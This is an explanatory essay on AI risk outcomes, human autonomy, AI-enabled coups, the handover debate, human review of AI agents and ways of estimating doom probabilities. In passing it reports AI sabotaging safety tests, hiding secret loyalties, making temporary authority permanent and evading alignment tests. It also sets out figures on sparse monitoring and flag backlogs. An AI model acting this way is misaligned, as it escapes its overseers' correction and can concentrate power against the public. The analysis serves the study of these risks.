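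### When a near miss is worse

Some possible outcomes are worse than extinction. Brian Tomasik, who runs the website Reducing Suffering, uses "near miss" for a case in which AI comes close to human values but gets something wrong with terrible results. An AI that almost shared human values might create enormous numbers of minds like ours and make them miserable, while an AI whose only goal was making paperclips would have no interest in such minds.

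In Tomasik's simplest example, developers give an AI a perfect description of everything people value, but a sign error makes the AI minimise it all. He admits this is a toy case and that careful checks should catch the error. In a less extreme case, an AI might try to fill the universe with happy minds but misunderstand what makes a mind happy, and so create vast numbers of people with depression or other severe mental illnesses.

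An instruction that is almost right sometimes does more harm than nonsense would. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's computer staff whether an email telling Podesta to change his password was real. An employee meant to call the email illegitimate but wrote "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account.

Tomasik thinks the danger of a near miss first rises and then falls as people do more alignment research. With no research, nobody points AI towards human values at all, and with perfect research nobody misses. To illustrate, suppose an AI must first aim at human values and then get the details right, and that research gives each step the same chance a of succeeding. The chance of a near miss is then

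P(near miss) = a × (1 − a)

If research raises a from 20% to 40%, the chance of a near miss rises from 16% to 24%, and the chance of complete success from 4% to 16%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a near miss would be. Once a is above 50%, more research makes a near miss less likely and complete success more likely.

For someone who mainly wants to reduce suffering, even a tiny chance of an AI's goal being reversed could matter. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain only a millionth of the suffering it could. If the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million, giving an AI a concern about suffering would do more harm than good on average. He calls this calculation simplistic and does not endorse its conclusion.

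He also doubts that near misses are worse overall than other failures. An AI indifferent to suffering might simulate creatures in agony whenever that was useful, while one close to human values might avoid the worst kinds of pain. He thinks people worried about near misses could achieve more by studying how to prevent them than by trying to increase or reduce alignment research as a whole.

A partial win that postpones superintelligence largely avoids this danger, because nobody gives an AI a version of human values and lets it rebuild the universe. An AI with a limited task, such as making two strawberries and then stopping, has far fewer ways to go horribly wrong.

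### Surviving and flourishing

A partial win could also leave most of what the future might offer out of reach. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, distinguishes surviving from flourishing. Surviving means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or permanent loss of power, and flourishing means improving the future that people get if they do. If S is the chance of surviving and F is the value of the future given survival, as a share of the best that people could feasibly achieve, then

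expected value = S × F

MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best possible one if humanity survives. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of the future from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as removing every risk to survival.

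The comparison changes a great deal for someone with a different view of the risks.

| Chance of surviving | Value of the future if people survive | Gain from perfect flourishing divided by gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 50% | 10% | 9 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.4 |

The top two rows use MacAskill's figures, and the rest apply his formula to different beliefs. A pessimist who gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving should consider the two problems equally large. Someone who expects survivors to build a nearly perfect world should care more about survival.

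The 10% figure is the hardest to accept. In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the *Better Futures* series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best futures are a narrow target, so people are unlikely to hit it unless they aim for it. One reason is that a future's value may be the product of several factors, so a low score on any one of them greatly reduces the total. A future that scored 60% of the maximum on each of five factors would be worth only about 8% of the best.

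*Is eutopia the default outcome?* defines one future as twice as good as another if a guarantee of the lesser one is as good as a 50% chance of the better one and a 50% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people. Someone who values that world at 10% of the best future would have to be willing to trade it for a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Many people would refuse, so they must think the common-sense utopia is worth more than 10% of the best future. If people are likely to end up with a world like it, the case for putting flourishing first becomes much weaker.

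People might also reach a narrow target by aiming at it. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but flight is common because engineers try to achieve it. MacAskill doubts that most people will aim for the best future, and is unsure how much anyone can do about that now. He considers this the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that flourishing is roughly as high a priority as survival.

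Moorhouse warns in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a low percentage can be misleading. A future worth a tiny fraction of the best one might still be far better than the present world.

How people achieve a partial win may affect what they can do with it. MacAskill notes that a world that barely avoids catastrophe is more likely to be badly coordinated, so survival by luck may lead to a worse future than survival through careful cooperation. He wants society to reach a state he calls "viatopia", in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many futures remain open, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. A secure agreement to postpone superintelligence could provide some of these conditions.

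### Ranking the results

The ranking of the possible outcomes depends on what someone values most. The table compares a view that puts human survival and flourishing first with one that puts preventing suffering first. It assumes that people who solve alignment use AI to reduce suffering, that a partial win leaves much of today's suffering in place, and that an AI that kills everyone creates little suffering afterwards.

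| Result | Survival and flourishing first | Preventing suffering first |
|---|---|---|
| People solve alignment and use AI well | 1 | 1 |
| Partial win | 2 | 3 |
| AI takeover with survivors | 3 | 4 |
| Extinction with little suffering afterwards | 4 | 2 |
| Near miss that creates vast suffering | 5 | 5 |

On the view that puts reducing suffering first, extinction moves from fourth place to second. That ranking could easily change because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out, futures without people could contain very different amounts of suffering. If the AI filled space with suffering minds for its own purposes, extinction would rank below a partial win. A partial win would also move up to second if the survivors went on to prevent more suffering than they caused.

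Ranking the outcomes does not show how far apart they are. If a partial win is worth 10% of the best future and extinction is worth nothing, then for someone who puts flourishing first, the gap between solving alignment and a partial win is nine times the gap between a partial win and extinction.

Both views rank the near miss as the worst outcome. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) describes preventing astronomical suffering as a common interest of many value systems, so people who disagree about extinction still have a reason to work together on safeguards against such suffering.

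## Would people still be in charge?

A society could avoid extinction and AI takeover, or even solve alignment, and still stop governing itself. People might not notice, because elections, courts and company boards could carry on much as before. To tell whether people have kept their autonomy, it helps to ask whether they can understand the main decisions that affect them, refuse or later reverse those decisions, and replace the systems that carry them out.

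"People" here means the public, acting through institutions such as parliaments and courts. Under a looser definition, the answer to all four questions could be yes even under a dictator with obedient AI.

*Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power* defines meaningful human control with a similar list. People must be able to comprehend an AI system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. These conditions apply to a single system and its operators, so a society could meet them for every system it uses and still depend on those systems too heavily to ever switch them off.

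People would have to understand an AI's decisions without following every step behind them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. Reading everything the agents wrote would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work. Nobody had to read it all, because a computer could verify the proof. A national budget can't be verified that way, so people need to know the main reasons for it, the alternatives and the likely consequences. They also need a way to test the explanation that doesn't depend on the system that gave it.

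People can also keep the right to refuse but have little real control. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes a trust handoff, in which AI systems have enough power that they could plausibly take over if they tried, from a decision handoff, in which they steer society in practice. A decision handoff doesn't require the systems to overrule anyone, because people may just go along with them. A commenter on the paper adds the case of a president who makes every decision himself but relies on an AI's briefings for all of them.

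If a committee approves 1,000 proposals from an AI in a row, the proposals may all have been good, or the committee may have stopped reading them. To find out which, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research suggest planting flawed proposals and counting how many people reject. Institutions also need to practise reversing an AI's decisions and replacing the AI. A hospital that can't run for a day without its AI can't really switch suppliers, even if its contract allows it to.

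### Institutions that no longer need people

One way to lose autonomy is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. The argument assumes that these institutions have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. If AI removes that need, the institutions could serve people less well even if no AI rebels.

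People have influence in the economy because employers need workers and sellers need customers. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes a company whose AI does the research, negotiates the contracts, allocates the capital and makes the products. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to remove them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar point in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* and adds that AI workers would be easier to manage because they don't need the same pay or motivation. As wages shrink, ordinary people control a smaller share of spending, and companies increasingly make products for other companies and their machines.

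Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Suppose a policy would bring a country's rulers gains worth 10% of national output, and the public could stop it only with a general strike. If the strike would halt 60% of output, the rulers should back down. If AI does nearly all the work and the strike would halt only 5%, they can ignore it, even if the constitution is the same.

Culture changes more slowly and is harder to measure. People have always passed on stories, beliefs and customs themselves, so a custom that ruined everyone who followed it had trouble spreading. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, and many of them have AI companions, ideas could spread for reasons that have little to do with whether they are good for anybody. These changes would also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws that favour it and pay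 for media that make it seem normal.

Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* objects that organisations don't face a stark choice between giving up control and missing the benefits of AI. People have always delegated work to others who might pursue their own goals, and have developed many ways to supervise them. None of these methods is free or perfect, but they work well enough that most people are comfortable hiring staff.

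This is a good reply to the claim that competition forces companies to stop supervising AI altogether. But companies already supervise it very lightly. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's published figures that its most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review about 50, or one in every one to two million. AI monitors check far more and select which to pass on, so the number people read doesn't by itself show how many problems get through. But nobody has published a test of how well the human reviewers catch what the monitors miss.

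Supervision also addresses only part of the problem. If machines replaced all the workers in a factory, those workers would lose the power to strike, even if the machines were perfectly supervised.

Another objection is that people could keep their influence through votes, taxes and shares in AI companies. Norway shows that this is possible, since it has remained democratic even though its government earns a great deal from oil, which needs few workers. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. The governments of other oil-rich states have had much less reason to listen to their citizens. The comparison suggests that ownership and legal rights could protect people who secure them before their labour loses its value.

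Ball accepts that nobody is in overall control of the world, but points out that no other species seriously competes with humans for resources. People can lose that collective position even though no single group of them ever ran the world. Some critics argue instead that humans have no control to lose, because they don't control the world today.

### Obedient AI in few hands

AI that perfectly obeys its operators could help them take power from everyone else. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and some of them may refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that AI could remove this need, and names three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI that is loyal to them alone. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or a few people could have sole access to the AI abilities that make a coup possible.

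Suppose a coup needs 1,000 soldiers to obey, and each independently has only a 1% chance of refusing. The chance that none refuses is about one in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one AI model replace the soldiers and all make the same choice, that chance rises to 99%. Real soldiers influence each other, and a coup can succeed despite some refusals, so human soldiers provide less protection than the first figure implies, but replacing them with copies of one model would still remove nearly all of it.

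Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, said in September that if companies succeeded in controlling superintelligence, they would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history" (CBS News, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). Better alignment, if it only means making AI more obedient, could therefore increase the danger of concentrated power.

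In *Against Against Handover*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers dividing control of an AI army by requiring the US president, the speaker of the House and the military chiefs to approve every order. He notes that these few people could agree to rule together. Requiring a majority of voters to approve each order would be safer, but he doubts that anyone would adopt it.

Alexander suggests giving AI soldiers a commitment to democracy, so that they would refuse to take part in a coup, as many human soldiers would. He admits that this is already a form of handover, because the government would ultimately depend on the soldiers' values. An army that always obeys can be ordered to overthrow the constitution, but letting it refuse gives it some power over the government. How much power it has depends on which orders it may refuse. Soldiers that reject only plainly illegal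 orders, and accept lawful changes to the law by voters, take much less power from people than soldiers that act on their own idea of the public good.

### Many obedient systems with rival masters

Spreading powerful AI widely would prevent a monopoly but create another problem. Each system might obey whoever controls it, and those controllers might be enemies. Even if all of them had solved alignment, that would not lead any of their systems to protect the public from the others.

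Suppose 100 governments, companies and individuals each control AI that could cause a catastrophe, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of using it to cause one. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 10% in the first year and 63% over ten years. With only five, it would be about 5% over ten years, but those five would have enormous power over everyone else.

These figures apply only if defence never works. If owners who want peace could use their systems to block an attack, having many owners might make the world safer. Obedient AI could also help rivals negotiate and check that each side keeps its promises. But if attacking is much easier than defending, a few reckless owners are enough to cause disaster, and the others will want to strike first or watch everyone closely. Either response could greatly reduce people's freedom.

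Rivalry also pressures each owner to remove people from decisions. If a general must approve every move by one side's system, that side will lose to a rival whose equally good system doesn't wait for approval. Both sides might therefore give up human control over final decisions, even if they would prefer to keep it.

### The argument over handover

In late 2026, people in the field argued openly about whether humans should give AI lasting authority. "The silent consensus" is Ball's term for a belief common among people building AI that humans will inevitably lose their place as the main actors in world affairs. Some welcome the prospect, while others dislike it but can't describe a convincing alternative. Ball rejects the belief, and says it doesn't require anyone to plot against humanity, because each decision to delegate can make sense by itself.

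Alexander defends some forms of handover. He distinguishes this from successionism, and he opposes the successionist view that AI should replace humans even at the cost of human interests. He argues that a state exists to provide services such as public order, coordination and redistribution, and asks why people who would accept a robot that collected rubbish better than a human should not accept one that legislated better.

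He imagines a US presidential election with four human politicians and a perfectly aligned Claude 10. The AI can't lie, wants only to serve the public, knows when to ask for advice and agrees with the voter more than any of its rivals do. He suspects many people would look for a hidden flaw to avoid saying whether they would vote for it. He thinks current politicians are bad enough that rejecting such a candidate would lead to deaths and a loss of freedom.

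The hypothetical is fair, but it assumes voters already know that the candidate is as good as it seems, which is the difficult part of the real decision. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models, including Hacker Opus, that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Until better tests exist, Alexander's argument shows at most that people should want a trustworthy AI president, without giving them a way to recognise one.

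An AI president might also leave people with more autonomy than the word "handover" suggests. If voters could remove it after four years and it left office when it lost an election, they could still refuse or reverse its policies and replace it. They would lose those powers if its authority were permanent or if nobody else still knew how to govern.

Alexander's third proposal would give each person an AI representative, trained on their political views, to study laws and negotiate with other people's representatives. People could override their representative and vote directly. Alexander points to California, where interest groups hide expensive clauses in ballot measures with attractive names. A representative that never tired of reading would find those clauses. The right to override preserves autonomy in principle, but it would protect people only if enough of them paid attention to use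 it.

Ball's objection applies even if AI governs well. He thinks people have a right to choose their own path whether or not they are the cleverest, just as nobody loses their citizenship because a neighbour has better judgement. He also sees civilisation as an inheritance that people built and must look after themselves. This won't persuade someone who cares only about results, and better tests of alignment wouldn't settle the disagreement, because someone who shares Ball's view might reject even a flawless AI ruler.

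In an essay, Forethought asks whether AI should make most high-stakes decisions even in the best possible future. It considers the worries that a handover would enable power grabs, make one set of decisions permanent, or work less well than a mixture of humans and AI. Permanence deserves the most weight, because people can correct a bad decision to delegate only if they can still take the authority back.

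Several senior people at AI companies have rejected handing control to AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared government by AI to autocracy, and said people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He often favours letting AI complete a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug, but he distinguishes this from governing.

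According to Mowshowitz, Leike has also disowned the silent consensus. But Leike's plan depends on AI that people trust more than themselves to do alignment research. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* says AI companies have in effect admitted that they will have to give safety work to AI once it starts improving itself. These positions are consistent if people hand over the research but keep the decisions. That could still be what *Types of Handoff to AIs* calls a trust handoff, because an AI that designed its successors' safeguards would be well placed to betray people even if it never had any decision-making authority.

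Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, also wants people to stay in control. As Mowshowitz describes Barak's plan, people would use AI to monitor and restrain other AI, and would keep aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones could never endanger the world. Barak says the current path will not achieve this. The plan would also require a limit on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

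Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Common Dreams reported. He believes a future where everyone has more power over their own life is possible, but that the whole industry would probably have to change course to reach it. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, agreed with much of this but complained that Wang didn't suggest what to do instead. Fithian wants companies to stop training frontier models immediately while the US negotiates an agreement with China.

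Executives reject handover in principle, but their companies are delegating more each month. Pistillo and colleagues divide the process into the work itself, the review of that work, and the decisions about what to do next. They think companies have nearly finished delegating the work and are quickly delegating the review. People still choose research directions and approve major steps, such as releasing a model. But in one Anthropic project, choosing the direction was the only meaningful thing a human did. The companies expect to be able to remove people entirely in 2027 or 2028.

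Companies have a strong incentive to delegate more of their research to AI. Anthropic has reported that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input. If nothing else slowed the work, removing the waits would make it five times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues fear that a company will unknowingly give control of its research to a misaligned AI, which could then train its faults into its successors and sabotage the tests that might reveal them. They want the US government to set a standard for reporting how much companies have delegated. Officials could then track the delegation, but reporting would not by itself slow it down.

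Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that developers who reject handover have no workable plan to avoid it, and that every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence at all, is either worse or too unstable to last. The evidence mostly supports his first claim. Wang offers no plan, Barak's depends on a limit that nobody knows how to set, and Ball concedes that it is hard to explain how people would keep control alongside vastly superhuman AI. A workable plan may still be possible, but when a company builds superintelligence and promises to keep people in charge, the public has to take the promise largely on trust.

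### Ways to keep the final say

People have proposed limiting how capable AI becomes, building AI that accepts correction, and lending it authority for a limited time.

| Proposal | Main costs | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on capability | Lost benefits and a very powerful regulator | It fails if a serious developer ignores it |
| AI that accepts correction | Slower decisions and more power for whoever gives the orders | Human checks may become a formality |
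| Temporary authority | The expense of keeping people able to take over again | Renewing the AI's authority is easier than ending it |

The website Keep The Future Human proposes closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence and building powerful tools instead. Developers could combine several AI systems, none of them close to AGI, with ordinary software to make a highly capable system, and people could still monitor how its parts worked together.

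A ban on superintelligence alone would prevent the most extreme loss of control, but AI of about human level could still replace most workers and soldiers, so gradual disempowerment and coups would remain possible. The lower cap that Keep The Future Human proposes would do more to protect autonomy but would give up more of AI's benefits.

EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* also points out that attempts to control AI can be expensive and meet fierce opposition because its potential benefits are very large. The option to halt development completely requires a regulator with a huge amount of power. People could end up protecting themselves from AI by creating an authority that they can't refuse or replace. Courts, elections and inspections by several countries could reduce that danger, although each would make it harder to act quickly.

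Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who strongly support a halt, say in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website for their book, that a halt shouldn't be permanent. They hope that much smarter humans could eventually solve the problem. People who adopted a cap would therefore still have to decide what should follow it.

If AI accepted correction, people could use more capable systems and still change their goals, stop them or overrule them, even when the systems disagreed. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power* argues that this could not work with superintelligence, because control sets people against something faster and better at strategy than they are. If the AI truly wanted people to correct it, they would not be competing with it. But they would still have to notice that something was wrong, and they might not understand its work well enough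 to do so.

The speed of human review would be a problem before then. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI incident in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people reviewed 50 a week, as they do at Anthropic, the backlog would take almost two years to clear. Companies could review flags faster in an emergency, but they have not shown that they could do it fast enough.

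Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies publish a list of decisions they will never delegate, such as starting large training runs, deploying new models internally and shutting agents down. The companies would also report any case where an agent made one of these decisions anyway. Such a list would be a small burden as long as the decisions are rare. The danger is that people will keep approving them without forming their own judgement.

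Even a small disadvantage matters when companies compete. Suppose a company that lets AI decide everything grows by 10% a year, and one that waits for people grows by 5%. If they start at the same size, the first will be about two and a half times as large after 20 years. Voluntary human control can survive this competition only if customers will pay for it or it prevents expensive mistakes. A law requiring every company to keep people in control would remove this disadvantage within one country, but not between countries.

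Giving AI temporary authority would let people rely on it during a dangerous period and decide later how much of the arrangement to keep. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers deferring to AI in a way that keeps options open and leaves decisions about long-run values to people. The proposal mostly assumes that someone has separately made sure the first AIs trusted in this way aren't secretly pursuing their own goals. If that assumption is wrong, an expiry date won't help much, because an AI with secret goals could use its temporary authority to make that authority permanent.

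*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* raises the possibility that AI systems would later hand decisions back to people. Until then, people would advise the systems on subjects the systems had not mastered, perhaps including philosophy, and comment on their proposals so that they could learn what people value. A commenter on the piece doubts that this would keep people able to govern, because judging a plan is different from making one, choosing under pressure and carrying it out. People learn to judge difficult work by doing it, and AI would take over the hardest decisions first. People would therefore lose the practice they most needed, and might not notice until they tried to take charge again.

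If 5% of experienced officials left each year and nobody learned to replace them, fewer than half would remain after 14 years. To prevent this, a government would have to keep training people for jobs that AI did better and give them real decisions to make. Courts could decide a random sample of cases without AI, and a ministry could work without it for a month each year. The results would often be worse than the AI's, and voters would have to accept this even when keeping people in practice seemed least necessary.

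## How should one judge a claim that there is a fighting chance?

A "fighting chance" of humanity getting AI safety right could mean 2% or 40%. The difference affects how much an improvement is worth and what kind of work makes sense. Even an exact number means little unless the speaker says which outcome it refers to and what they assume people will do in the meantime.

### What one bit of improvement is worth

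People who argue about small chances often measure them in log odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and a 1% chance has odds of 1/99. Log odds are the logarithm of that number. With base 2 the unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the odds:

log odds in bits = log₂(p / (1 − p))

The same bit adds very different amounts to the chance of success, depending on the starting point.

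| Chance now | Log odds | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −10.0 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.6 | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | −3.2 | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 0 | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 95% | 5 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

What Yudkowsky calls the logistic success curve plots the chance of success against the log odds. It is shaped like an S, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Near the bottom, even very good work barely raises the chance of success. Starting from 0.1%, a gain of five bits, each of which doubles the odds, would raise the chance to only 3%, but five more would raise it to just over 50%. Someone who watched only the percentage would think the first half of the work had been almost useless.

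Bits add up this way only if each project multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever else people do. Two safeguards that cover the same gap add less together than the sum of what each would add alone. A test that detects danger helps more if a government is able to act on the result.

### Dignity, luck and outs

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity. He thought the chance of survival was so low that doubling it would take it "from 0% to 0%", and that people would find it hard to keep working for so small a gain. He suggested that they count bits of dignity instead, with a project that doubled the odds of survival earning humanity one bit even if everyone still died. Some readers took the post as a joke because of its date, but *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* replied that month that he had said much the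 same on other days.

Counting bits lets people compare plans that all look hopeless. Yudkowsky accepted that enough bits might in principle save everyone, but he did not expect it. He thought that if humanity did survive, it would be because he had misunderstood the problem and it was easier than he believed, and because people who had faced the facts were in a position to take advantage of that.

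Yudkowsky warned against assuming whatever would make a plan work on the grounds that everyone is doomed otherwise. He wrote that if betting everything on an improbable assumption were ever justified, a person could do it only once. People who make such assumptions rarely stop at one. If a plan needs rival companies to stop training, a new monitoring method to succeed and progress to slow down, and each has an independent 20% chance, all three will happen in fewer than one case in 100. In the other cases, the plan may be useless or harmful.

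Karnofsky, who argued in 2023 that luck might be enough, thought humanity was in a position where every bit of improvement could help. That includes unglamorous work such as improving security, setting standards and earning regulators' trust. People who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to value little except buying time and finding brilliant researchers. Karnofsky suspected that this view was convenient for people who would rather do research than politics.

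*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but not his slogan about dying with dignity. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a losing player's outs are the draws that could still win the game. A good player identifies them and plays so that getting one would be enough to win. The author finds looking for outs more motivating than thinking about death, and mentions a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation after repeatedly hearing that every plan would fail.

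Commenters replied that a card player can often count her outs, but that nobody facing advanced AI can. Someone who believes she has found the only way to survive may take drastic action that ruins another way she hadn't noticed. One commenter imagined a hundred people each playing to their own outs and working at cross-purposes.

Playing to an out can also look like the shortcut Yudkowsky warned against, but someone playing to an out can work on one necessary part of a plan while admitting that the other parts will probably fail. A researcher who improves monitoring in case companies agree to slow down is playing to an out, because better monitoring would still be useful if they didn't. Someone who helps a company go faster because she assumes alignment will be easy is taking the shortcut.

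Bits, or doublings of the odds of survival, are a poor guide for anyone who isn't sure how bad the situation is. Suppose someone thinks humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. One project would add four bits in the bad case, raising the chance to 1.6%, and nothing in the good case. Another would raise the chance from 50% to 60% in the good case, which is only 0.6 bits, and do nothing in the bad one. The first project adds more bits on average, but the second is the better choice for people who want humanity to survive, because it raises the overall chance by 5 percentage points and the first raises it by only 0.7.

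### Multiplying six premises

The choice of strategy therefore depends on where humanity is on the curve. One way to estimate that is to break a disaster into steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists six things that would all have to happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* quickly does the same.

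| What would have to be true by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 85% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| 3. AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
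| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith did not put much weight on his 5%. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from roughly 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also treated the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises was false. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to above 10%.

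Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of about one half, so an argument with n steps will tend to produce an answer of about

1 / 2ⁿ

If each step has a 50% chance, the probability that all of them happen is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. A writer can therefore lower the estimate just by dividing the argument into more steps. MIRI's researchers call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

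People underestimate the chance that a series of premises will all come true when they forget how much they should learn about the later premises from the early ones. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless, in which case each of six premises has a 90% chance, or careful, in which case each has a 30% chance. At first, every premise looks 60% likely, and multiplying six 60% chances together gives 5%. But if the first premise comes true, the world is probably careless, so the second becomes 75% likely. If that also comes true, the third becomes 84% likely, and the later ones approach 90% as the pattern continues. The correct probability that all six come true is 27%.

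Carlsmith replied that some arguments have many independent steps, and that multiplying their probabilities is then correct, as with a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought the difficulty of alignment had little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives or how well society responds, so a person could reasonably doubt each of these separately. This is a good defence of using several premises, but it doesn't show that he had raised the probabilities of the later ones enough to reflect the assumption that the earlier ones were true. He told Soares he was considering a stronger correlation between trillion-dollar damage and a complete loss of power.

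Soares also showed that the same method can make survival look unlikely. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, with chances of 50%, 75% and 60% respectively. Humanity's chance of survival is then only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that survival might not require all three. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related criticism that the original report focuses on how people might avoid a catastrophe instead of how they might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

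A group of superforecasters later assessed Carlsmith's premises and put the overall risk at 1%. They gave the last three premises 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.5%, and including the first three lowers the product further. A group's figures need not multiply to its overall estimate, because they combine different people's answers. But the gap is another reason to ask for a direct estimate of the risk as well as the product of the premises.

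The six premises are more useful for finding where people disagree than for determining how large the risk is. If Carlsmith had adopted Soares's figures for only the third and fifth premises, his estimate of the risk would have risen from 5% to 27%. Those premises concern how hard it is to make AI that doesn't seek power, and whether people could stop a disaster that had already started. Evidence about either would do more to narrow their disagreement than another estimate of the total risk.

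### One person, several numbers

Christiano's estimates show how much the odds depend on which outcome is being estimated. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out his 2023 estimates, which put the chance of AI takeover at 22%, with 15% from systems that people build and 7% from later systems that AI builds. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Of that 20%, 11 points came from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars.

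Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within the same ten years at 46%. He got there by adding 22% for takeover, 9% for deaths without a takeover, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia. A journalist could accurately have reported his estimate of the risk from AI as 20%, 22% or 46%.

Christiano's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover has hardly changed since 2023, if one compares the figures with the most similar assumptions. In November 2026 he put the risk at a coin flip for AI built as quickly and easily as possible. In 2023 he put it at about 50% for systems that people build, assuming nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover. Building AI as fast as possible isn't quite the same as making no effort, but the 50% is a closer comparison than his earlier 22%, which took into account whatever people would probably do to prevent a takeover.

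His view of the timing has changed more. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. By September 2026, he saw a meaningful risk of losing control very soon. He says nobody has a reference class, or set of similar past cases, for estimating how often such an event happens.

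Some well-known estimates are not for a clearly defined event. Transformer reports that Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Two people could accept that figure with one thinking of extinction and the other of a dictatorship, and they would want different responses.

### What surveys ask

Surveys of experts have the same difficulty. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington state, that the median AI researcher surveyed by the research group AI Impacts saw about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". But in its 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes a takeover that leaves survivors.

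Small changes to such a question can shift the answers more than they should. In both years, researchers asked about future AI advances in general gave a median of 5%. Those asked only about people's inability to control advanced AI gave a median of 10%, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, and many had probably never needed a precise figure before.

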